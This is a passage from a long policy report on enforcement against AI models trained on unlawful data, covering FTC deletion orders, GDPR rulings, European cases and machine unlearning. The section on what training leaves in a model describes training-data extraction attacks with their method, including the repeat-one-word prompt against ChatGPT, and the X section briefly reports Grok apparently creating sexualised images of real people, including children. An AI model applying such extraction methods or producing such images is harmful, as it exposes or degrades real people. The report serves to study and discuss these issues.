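Payments still do little to deter individual officers. Law professor Joanna Schwartz found in 2014 that governments paid 99.98% of the money plaintiffs won in civil rights cases against large American police forces. Any deterrence must work through managers who want to protect their budgets or politicians who answer to voters. Chicago's mayor wants to borrow $480 million over two years for police settlements, including $260.8 million for 17 people whom a corrupt detective framed for murder, according to Miller. Aldermen argued at length over the borrowing on 30 November and postponed a vote on four more settlements. The cost has evidently become a political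 problem, but borrowing makes it easier for politicians to accept because future taxpayers will pay much of it.

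## Can regulators and courts act against a model trained on unlawful data?

Regulators can order a company to destroy a model built on unlawful data, and the FTC has done so several times since 2019. Its best-known orders concerned specialised models, and no company fought them in court. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are harder to act against because the published methods for removing one person's data from them are either expensive or unreliable. An authority may therefore have to choose between a weak measure and destroying the whole model.

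### What training leaves in a model

A language model starts as a long list of numbers, called parameters, with random values. Training repeats four steps:

1. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and gives each one a number.
2. The model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next.
3. The software compares this estimate with the token that really comes next.
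4. It changes the parameters very slightly, so that the right token would have been a little more likely.

After a model trains on trillions of tokens, its parameters reflect grammar, facts and style. The developer needs only the parameters to run the model, so deleting the training texts does not change its answers. The developer also can't subtract one text's contribution, because every later adjustment started from parameters that the text had already changed.

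A model keeps only a faint trace of most texts in its training data, but it can memorise some word for word. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and checked the 1,800 passages that looked most likely to be memorised. Of these, 604 came verbatim from the training data, and dozens of those contained people's names or contact details. Carlini's group later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise a text the more often it appears in the data. Passages are also easier to extract when the attacker already knows the words before them.

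In 2023 a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and printed other text, some of it from its training data. The team extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages this way for about $200. But they could not choose what the model printed, so someone looking for a particular person's address would have had much less success.

### Deleting a face from a database

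A face-search system consists of a neural network that turns any photograph of a face into a face template, and an ordinary database of photographs, templates and web addresses. If the company deletes someone's entries from the database, searches stop returning that person, and results for everyone else stay the same.

Deletion still has practical problems. The company's crawlers may find the same photographs again, and to recognise and reject them the company has to keep a template of the face of the person who wanted to be removed. It also has to know whose entries to delete. Clearview has this problem with the British order to delete UK residents' data.

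The neural network is more like a language model, since its parameters mix the effects of every face in the training data. It usually contains no list of names, but it can sometimes still reveal people's faces. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed recognisable faces from a small face-recognition model using only a person's name and the model's confidence scores. That model had a separate output for each of a few dozen people, which made the attack much easier than it would be against a system like Clearview's.

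### When does the GDPR treat a model as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a company that can show its model is anonymous may run it without a lawful basis. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) when a model qualifies. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which national authorities must take into account. There must be an insignificant likelihood that anyone could extract training data about people directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that anyone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The test covers all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

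Authorities decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, and a company's assertion that it is anonymous isn't enough. The company has to document what it did to limit personal data in training and how well the model resists known attacks. A model whose purpose is to provide personal data, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, automatically fails the test.

If a company trained its model unlawfully, the consequences for later use depend on whether personal data remain in the model and who is using it:

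| Situation | What unlawful training means for later use |
|---|---|
| Personal data remain, and the developer uses the model | An order to delete the data also stops the developer from using them in the model. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the breach counts against it. |
| Personal data remain, and another company uses the model | That company must check where the data came from. It cannot ignore a regulator's or court's finding that the training was unlawful. |
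| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the breach does not affect later use. |

In all three cases, an authority can still penalise the original breach. It may fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB's list of factors to weigh includes the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data, and technical and financial feasibility. An authority can also consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Some national laws are stricter. Italy's, for example, bars anyone from using data processed in breach of the data protection rules.

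The third situation leaves a gap in deterrence. A company can unlawfully copy millions of people's posts, train a better product on them, make sure the product doesn't reveal any of them, and keep the product. It may have to pay a fine, but it keeps the gain, G. This follows from the purpose of the GDPR, which is to protect the people in the data, not to confiscate profits.

The opinion also doesn't analyse Article 9's stricter rules on sensitive data, so it leaves open how they apply to models trained on faces.

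### Hamburg's view that nothing personal remains

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information had taken a much more permissive position. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. For example, a model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The parameters make "ller" likely to follow "Mü", which Hamburg considers a fact about German rather than about anyone called Mia Müller. By contrast, the vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data exist to identify a particular car or device.

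Hamburg's second argument relies on the Court of Justice's rule that a way of identifying someone does not count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate time, money and labour. According to Hamburg, extraction attacks need expert skill and the original training data, without which nobody can tell a memorised passage from an invented one. They may also be illegal in Germany.

If this is right, people can ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase the chatbot's output about them, but they have no such rights over the model itself. A company that uses someone else's model could also legally keep using it after a regulator found the training unlawful, though developers must still obey the law during training.

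The first argument is the weaker of the two. A digital photograph is also a list of numbers, none of which describes a face, yet it can be personal data. Hamburg rejects a similar comparison with encryption, arguing that no key can restore a model's complete training data. But that does not help a person whose phone number appears in the model's output. The EDPB took this approach, reasoning that parameters can hold information about people in mathematical form if someone can extract it.

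The ChatGPT attack also weakens the argument about effort. It cost $200, and the researchers confirmed the passages without OpenAI's dataset by comparing them with a large collection of public web text they had assembled themselves. Hamburg's point that developers block such attacks once they learn of them is stronger, and OpenAI did block this one.

The law firm Vischer (2024) takes a middle position that fits the evidence better. It argues that a model contains only the few pieces of personal data it memorised because they appeared often in training, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. Whether anyone is likely to enter such a prompt depends on the application. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), also disagrees with Hamburg about the facts, since it accepts that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. It held a public consultation on the problem in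 summer 2025.

### The FTC's model deletion orders

In the United States, the FTC has made companies destroy models without asking whether any personal data remained in them. Four cases show how the remedy developed:

| Company | Date | What it had to destroy | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | November 2019 | Facebook data, and algorithms or equations derived from them | None |
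| Everalbum | 2021 | Photographs, face templates and models | None |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo | March 2022 | Children's data and models built with them | $1.5 million |
| Rite Aid | December 2023 | Images of customers and algorithms built with them | None |

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data about Facebook users and their friends through an app. The FTC's *Final Order* required the company to delete the data and everything derived from them within ten days, and to provide a sworn statement that it had done so. The company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the case, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The order could deter other companies, but little of Cambridge Analytica's own activity remained for it to stop.

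The first real test was the FTC's case against Everalbum. The company ran Ever, a free photo storage app, and used the photographs to improve face-recognition software that it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It had promised users that they could keep face recognition off and that it would delete their pictures if they closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete the photographs of people who had closed their accounts within 30 days. Within 90 days, it also had to delete the face templates of users who had not consented and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data.

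The FTC checked compliance mainly through statements the company made under penalty of perjury. For the order's 20-year term, the FTC can demand records, interview staff and have its own people pose as customers. After the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* campaign, the FTC was unusually open and published the company's report instead of making people request it.

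In that report, the company, now called Paravision, told the FTC that it had made all the required deletions on time. It had closed the app in September 2020, before the settlement, and said it had trained the software it now sold on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images from suppliers who had to obtain consent. It also said its software ranked among the best in the world. The order made the company give up the models it had built from its users' photographs but did not drive it out of face recognition.

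The order against WW, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, included a fine because the law on children's data allows one. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* reports that the order set the same deadline and required the same sworn statement for the models as Everalbum's. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Its order also required it to tell other companies to delete what they had built from its images, and banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. According to Mintz (2024), the case was the first time the FTC had used its power over unfair practices against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI.

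### Did the orders continue in 2025 and 2026?

The FTC has moved away from model deletion under President Trump. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review its orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the first result, in December 2025, when the FTC cancelled its order against the maker of an AI writing tool. That case did not involve deleting a model, but it shows that a company under a 20-year order can now hope to have it cancelled early.

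The clearest sign that the FTC may be moving away from deletion orders came on 30 March 2026, when it settled with the dating site OkCupid. In 2014 the site had given nearly three million users' photographs, with location and other data, to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars OkCupid for 20 years from misrepresenting its privacy practices but doesn't require payment or deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that data and algorithm deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he kept all options open. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

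Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the OkCupid data, and told a member of Congress, Lori Trahan, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photographs, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything. Publicity and questions from a politician seem to have prompted the deletions, which the settlement did not try to secure. Clarifai didn't say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

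American courts have not filled the gap either, and the judge in *Rodriguez v. Google* refused to order any models destroyed.

### Does deletion take away the gain?

The argument for model deletion is that a company should not profit from breaking the law. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, said companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" (quoted by Mintz). In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2021) welcomed the Everalbum order for making the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted it with earlier settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data.

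Deletion matters even more where the FTC cannot impose a fine, as in Everalbum's case. Chopra regretted that the company paid nothing. He also noted that it had taken more care with users in Illinois, Texas and Washington, which had their own biometric laws, so the company evidently could respond to a credible threat.

How much of the gain deletion removes depends mostly on timing. Suppose a model earns €50 million a year for three years, until a better one replaces it. A deletion order after one year takes away €100 million of the €150 million. An order after three years takes away nothing, because the company would have retired the model anyway. Clarifai deleted its models about twelve years after it received the photographs, by which time face recognition had changed completely. A company also keeps the customers that the deleted model brought in.

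Deletion orders therefore need to come quickly or be combined with a payment for past profits. European authorities could also ban the use of the model while they investigate.

### Retraining, filtering and unlearning

Retraining without the unlawful data is the most reliable alternative to deleting the model. It is feasible for a small face-recognition model, and Paravision was soon selling software that it said it had trained on other images. Retraining a large language model is expensive. Stanford University's AI Index estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $78 million, which no company would pay each time one person asked for erasure.

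Developers regularly train new models. Leaving someone's data out of the next one takes little extra computing, although the developer first has to find every text about that person. An authority could therefore order the developer to exclude the data from its next model and retire the old one by a fixed date. People would have to wait some months, but court cases usually take much longer.

Output filters are far cheaper. They check each answer and block it if it contains, say, a particular name or phone number. The information stays in the parameters, so a reworded question may still bring it out, and anyone who has a copy of the model can run it without the filter. Filters can also block too much. In late 2024 ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, which many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

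Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. One approach plans for this before training. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each and letting the models vote. To forget someone, the developer retrains only the model that saw their data. With S parts and k people who ask for erasure, each with data in one random part, the expected share of the training to repeat is:

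1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

If the training data is split into 20 parts and a separate model is trained on each, one deletion request means repeating 5% of the training, but 50 requests mean repeating about 92%. The method therefore saves little unless requests are rare. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, which would be a serious handicap for a language model.

The other approach adjusts the finished model. The developer might train it briefly to make the unwanted text less likely, while training it on other text to preserve its abilities. This is cheap, but in tests published in 2024 it often hid the information without removing it:

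- Weijia Shi and colleagues tried eight methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most methods reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided seriously leaking whether the text had been in the training data. The methods also made the models worse at other things.
- Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the parameters of unlearned models to fewer digits, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Before rounding, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After rounding, it was 83%, because unlearning had changed the parameters so little that rounding often cancelled the change.
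- Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about other, unrelated ones from the forgotten set. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy.

A newer unlearning method may pass all three tests, but a regulator should ask for the test results before accepting unlearning in place of retraining. Unlearning would already be useful for a chatbot that only its developer controls, because ordinary users cannot round or retrain its parameters.

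### The objections

Destroying a model can be disproportionate to the breach. The Everalbum order covered any model developed even "in part" with the unlawful data. If an authority applied that wording to a language model trained on ten billion documents and found a million of them unlawful, the developer would lose the whole model over 0.01% of its data. The EDPB's preference for erasing only the unlawful data avoids this. But the case against destroying the model is much weaker if the developer had no lawful basis for copying any of the personal data, because the breach then affects a large part of the dataset.

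Deletion can also harm hospitals, schools and businesses that did nothing wrong but built services on the model. A 90-day deadline could leave them without a replacement. A longer deadline would protect them, but it would also let the developer earn more from the breach. An authority could resolve this by letting existing customers keep using the model for a limited time and making the developer hand over the income from that period.

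An authority first has to show that the developer used the data, which is hard because developers rarely publish their datasets. Researchers have designed tests to infer from a model's answers whether a particular text was in its training data, but in 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues found that in most settings these did barely better than guessing. Authorities will therefore usually need the developer's internal records. The GDPR helps because it makes the company responsible for demonstrating that it complied.

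Second, someone has to check that the developer destroyed the model. A developer can keep a copy of the parameters on a single hard drive, or train a new model on the old one's outputs before deleting it. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody outside the company knows whether models derived from Clarifai's survive elsewhere. A sworn statement has some force, because a manager who lies can go to prison and employees can report the lie, but it is much weaker than an inspection by someone who knows what to look for.

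Orders are hardest to enforce against models that developers have already released for download. An order has to come before release to have its full effect, because a developer can delete its own copy but can't recall the thousands that others have made. Under the GDPR, the developer may have to notify companies that received the data, and a European company that knows of a ruling against the model can't simply keep using it if personal data remain in it. An authority could also ask the websites that host the model to remove it. But the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal use at home, and companies outside Europe may ignore the ruling, as Clearview ignored its fines.

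## Have privacy cases changed how AI developers collect data?

Privacy cases have made AI developers explain what data they collect, give people a way to object and sometimes postpone a launch, but they have not stopped developers from training on personal data from the public web. European regulators won most of these changes by threatening to stop a product, and hardly any through fines. A copyright case, by contrast, led to a $1.5 billion payment.

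### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, exposed some users' data to other users. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there. One of the Garante's objections was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its model.

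According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority soon offered to let ChatGPT return if, by 30 April, OpenAI improved its notices, respected the rights of users and non-users, and settled the legal basis for training. The service returned in late April. Semafor's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* reports that OpenAI had added an article about how it trains on personal data, a form EU users could use to object, a more visible privacy policy and an age check for Italians. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) found that non-users could also fill in the form, but that it was unclear what OpenAI did with objections.

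OpenAI made these changes within a month and without a fine. It had good reason to hurry because each day of delay kept it out of a large market and the changes cost little. None of them removed anything from the model it had already trained.

### The fine that a Rome court annulled

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had not told people enough, had no age checks at launch and had failed to report the March 2023 breach. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Italy Fines OpenAI over ChatGPT Privacy Rules Breach*. The company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

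In March 2025 a judge suspended OpenAI's fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 she annulled the whole decision solely on the question of which authority could act, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so it had no lead authority and each national regulator could act in its own country. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*, OpenAI made its new Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data from 15 February 2024. The Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary that day, three weeks after Italy's regulator, the Garante, opened formal proceedings. The Garante referred the breaches it thought were ongoing to the Irish regulator and kept those it considered finished.

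The judge rejected that division. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made its final decision. She added that if the power to act depended on whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the authority could investigate it.

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can still punish OpenAI for the launch. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take over the case (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The legal paper *Establish, Then Escape?* argues that the regulator probably cannot, because OpenAI had no Irish establishment at the time. ADVANT Nctm's reading fits the EDPB's opinion better, since under that opinion proceedings continue before the new authority. But the opinion does not bind judges,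 and OpenAI could use the paper's argument to challenge any Irish fine.

Even on the more favourable reading, a developer under investigation in several countries can open an office in one of them and have every unfinished case start again there. That lowers p, the chance of paying, and lengthens the delay. The file would also go to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has so far closed at least one complaint against OpenAI without a finding. The Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution of the complaint and its consequent withdrawal* (2025) concerns that complaint, which reached Ireland through the Dutch authority.

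In 2023 regulators in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT, but by March 2026 no European authority except Italy's had published a final decision on its launch. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes this but argues that the breaches were hard to dispute. In June ADVANT Nctm described the Italian part of the case as closed "for now".

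### Replika and DeepSeek

The Garante blocked the chatbot Replika weeks before it blocked ChatGPT. Replika, made by the San Francisco company Luka, acts as a virtual friend or partner, and the Garante was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable users. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data, an inadequate privacy notice and no effective age check. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind the app.

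When the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

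About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, because it has no EU establishment and therefore no lead authority. *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that, under the Rome ruling, DeepSeek could defeat a fine and every other pending case by opening a European office a month before the fine was issued.

DeepSeek responded much as Clearview had, but the Italian order had more effect because DeepSeek needs Apple and Google to reach most phones. Both companies have large businesses in Europe that they would not risk for DeepSeek. Clearview's product reaches American police without passing through any company that a European regulator can pressure.

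### X and Grok

In July 2024, users of the social network X discovered that a default setting let the company train its chatbot Grok on their posts. X relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, according to Kelly and O'Shea, and complainants replied that its privacy policy had not made this clear.

The Irish regulator applied to the High Court in August 2024 for an urgent order against X. The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X* reports that the regulator had never used this power before. X promised to stop using posts it had collected from Europeans between 7 May and 1 August 2024, and the regulator dropped the case in September when X made the promise permanent. X paid nothing, and no court ruled on whether training AI on the posts was lawful.

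noyb considered this too soft and complained in nine countries. According to Silicon UK's *Ireland Data Regulator Opens X Probe Over Grok AI Training*, it objected that the regulator's court case had mainly concerned safeguards and X's lack of cooperation. The regulator took up the question of lawfulness in April 2025, when the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into training on public posts. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that Grok had apparently created. It had announced no decision in either by early December 2026.

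Meanwhile, X found a new source of data in its AI agent, Grok Bot, which gathers information, including information about other people, while it carries out tasks for a user. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), citing POLITICO, reports that X had trained models on this information and suspended the practice in November 2026 at the regulator's request.

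Several other companies had also intended to train on private messages and emails that their agents could read, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December. They have now promised not to. This protects people who write to someone with such an agent, since these people probably don't know the agent exists and so cannot object. The regulator did not name the companies, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if one of them breaks its promise.

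### Meta's pause and return

In the spring of 2024, Meta told Europeans that it would train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The privacy group noyb complained, the Irish regulator pressed the company, and in June Meta paused the plan. During the pause, the regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for its opinion on AI models.

Meta resumed AI training on 27 May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection form, steps to remove identifying details from the data and filters on the model's output. The Cross-Border Data Forum concludes that these conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal". But Meta still drew mainly on public posts and still relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, so people's data was included unless they objected.

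A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, had tried to stop the training a few days before it began, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction on 23 May. On a preliminary assessment, the judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no milder method would achieve it as effectively. They noted that search engines could already find the posts, that Meta had said it would remove details such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. They also counted it in Meta's favour that the Irish regulator had declined to stop the company. There was no appeal from this decision. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because it was not urgent enough.

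The Cologne ruling does little to protect people who appear in a friend's public photograph, because they cannot make it private and may not have an account from which to object. The judges recognised that the training would affect such people and that some posts would contain sensitive data, but did not think this justified a ban. A full trial could reach a different result, but by then the developer would have trained several generations of models on the posts.

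The pause delayed Meta's use of the posts by almost a year, and its AI assistant did not reach most EU countries until March 2025. Because Meta was competing with other AI developers, these delays may well have cost it more than a fine like OpenAI's.

### Supervision before launch

Most of the Irish regulator's work on AI takes place in private and before a product is on sale. The Data Protection Commission (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2025 it discussed about 180 AI products and services with developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and, despite its answer to Italy, DeepSeek. Most of the discussions ended in recommendations. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the regulator calls this voluntary model "quasi-regulatory" and says it can influence a design before any processing starts. Of the resulting decisions, 72% involved transparency (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's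 DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*).

Intervening before a model is finished helps because developers cannot easily remove personal data afterward. But a company that follows a regulator's recommendation pays no penalty for having planned to break the law, and rivals learn little from a private conversation.

Similarly, when Meta launched its Muse AI product in Britain in November 2026, it agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026).

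### Why American privacy suits failed early

American lawyers sued over training data soon after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 sixteen anonymous plaintiffs accused OpenAI of stealing the personal information of millions of people and asked for $3 billion. They withdrew the case that September. A federal judge in California dismissed a similar suit in May 2024 because he could not assess the legal claims in a long complaint full of general warnings about AI. Another judge dismissed a suit against Google the next month, and the plaintiffs' lawyers then pursued only copyright claims.

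In January 2025, a plaintiff sued LinkedIn, alleging that it had trained AI on private messages. The plaintiff withdrew the suit nine days later, after LinkedIn showed the plaintiff's lawyers that it had not.

Even lawsuits over face data could fail. Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) after the companies downloaded a dataset of about a million Flickr photographs that IBM had compiled for face recognition research. A federal judge ruled for both companies in 2022 because too little of their conduct had taken place in Illinois.

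These plaintiffs could rarely prove that a developer had used their own data. Courts are reluctant to find a concrete injury when a developer copies something a person has made public. Outside a few statutes, plaintiffs also had no fixed sum to claim.

Claims about intercepted conversations have done better. In February 2025 a California judge allowed a lawsuit against Google by people who had called companies such as Verizon, which used Google's AI software to monitor the calls. She reasoned that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models. The callers knew they had made the calls and could claim fixed damages under the same state wiretapping law as Flo app users.

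### What authors won from Anthropic

Authors who sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, did not face the problems that the privacy plaintiffs did. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, and that Anthropic could lawfully buy and scan printed books. But he ruled that keeping a library of pirated copies was not fair use.

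American copyright law sets statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The class covered about 482,000 works, so Anthropic faced at least $362 million in damages if it lost at trial, and in theory up to $72 billion. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion over two years, or about $3,100 per work, and the judge gave preliminary approval that month.

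The size of the payment depended on the fixed sums and on lawyers being able to identify the class members. Copyright owners had registered their books, so lawyers could find out who belonged to the class by checking a list of downloaded files against a public register. There is no register of people whose posts are in a training set, so they would have to come forward themselves, which very few Germans did over Facebook's data leak.

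The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not to delete or retrain any model. It gave no licence for future training, and the authors kept their claims over anything Claude might reproduce from their books and over conduct after August 2025.

The lesson for other developers was to obtain books lawfully, which costs money but doesn't require them to change how they train their models. A privacy equivalent would be harder to design, because a developer cannot buy consent from everyone who appears on the web. It can buy access from a platform, as Google reportedly did in 2024 when it agreed to pay Reddit, rather than Reddit's users, about $60 million a year for the users' posts.

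### The EU's ban on scraping faces

The EU's AI Act forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that creates or expands a face-recognition database through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, violators have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For small and medium-sized companies, however, the maximum fine is the lower of the two limits. If Clearview AI counts as one, as its 2024 revenue of about $16 million suggests, the most it could owe is roughly $1.1 million. By comparison, the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million under the GDPR. The rule protects start-ups from ruinous fines, but a small company can run a face-scraping business, so the Act's top penalty is smallest for the firms most likely to incur it.

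The ban also does not cover most AI training. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude databases that are not used to recognise people, such as a collection of faces for training an image generator. No fine for untargeted scraping is publicly known.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would state in the GDPR that developers may rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI, unless the person's interests outweigh theirs or another law requires consent. Developers would have to tell people about this use of their data and give them an unconditional right to object. Another change would let a developer keep sensitive data that entered a training set despite precautions, if removing it would take disproportionate effort and it did not appear in the model's output.

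The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject that change.

The proposals in the package have moved at different speeds. Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on the AI Act changes in May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026). The GDPR changes are in a separate proposal, and in June ADVANT Nctm still described them as yet to emerge.

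The new legal basis would change less for large developers than it seems to, because the EDPB already accepts that legitimate interests can justify training, and the Cologne court agreed. It would do more to weaken regulators' bargaining position. Meta paused partly because it could not be sure its plan was lawful, and a developer with explicit permission would have less reason to negotiate.

### The payments compared with revenue

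AI developers' revenue has grown so fast that a penalty becomes smaller relative to it within months of being announced. The table shows how long each company needed to earn the sum at the time, and how long it would have taken in spring 2026. OpenAI's revenue was then about $2 billion a month, and Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $30 billion.

| Payment | Revenue at the time | Time to earn it then | Time to earn it in spring 2026 |
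|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Italian fine, €15 million (annulled) | About $3.7 billion in 2024 | A day and a half | Six hours |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors, $1.5 billion | Over $5 billion a year in August 2025 | Three and a half months | 18 days |

The Italian fine was more severe than it looks. OpenAI's turnover was only about $1 billion in 2023, so the Garante imposed around two fifths of the maximum. As with Google, the maximum has since risen with the company's revenue. Based on 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, it would be about $520 million if Ireland fined OpenAI for the same conduct.

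### Opt-outs, delays and unchanged datasets

Opt-outs and notices are now common among the big developers in Europe. Regulators also delayed several launches. In June 2023, for example, Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after the Irish regulator said it had received too little information. Google released Bard there a month later with more privacy controls.

These opt-outs, like Clearview's, help only people who know about them, and objecting after training does not change the finished model. Training on user data unless people opt out has spread despite regulators' attention. LinkedIn, for example, stopped training on British users' data in September 2024 after the ICO raised concerns, then began training on both British and EU users' data in November 2025, with the setting on by default.

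Developers have promised not to use private messages, and X gave up three months of posts. Regulators could identify these sources before or shortly after the companies started using them. No European authority has made a large developer destroy a language model or retrain it without unlawfully collected data. The web pages used to train the first ChatGPT were scraped before any of these cases, and OpenAI built a business on them before any authority asked what they contained.
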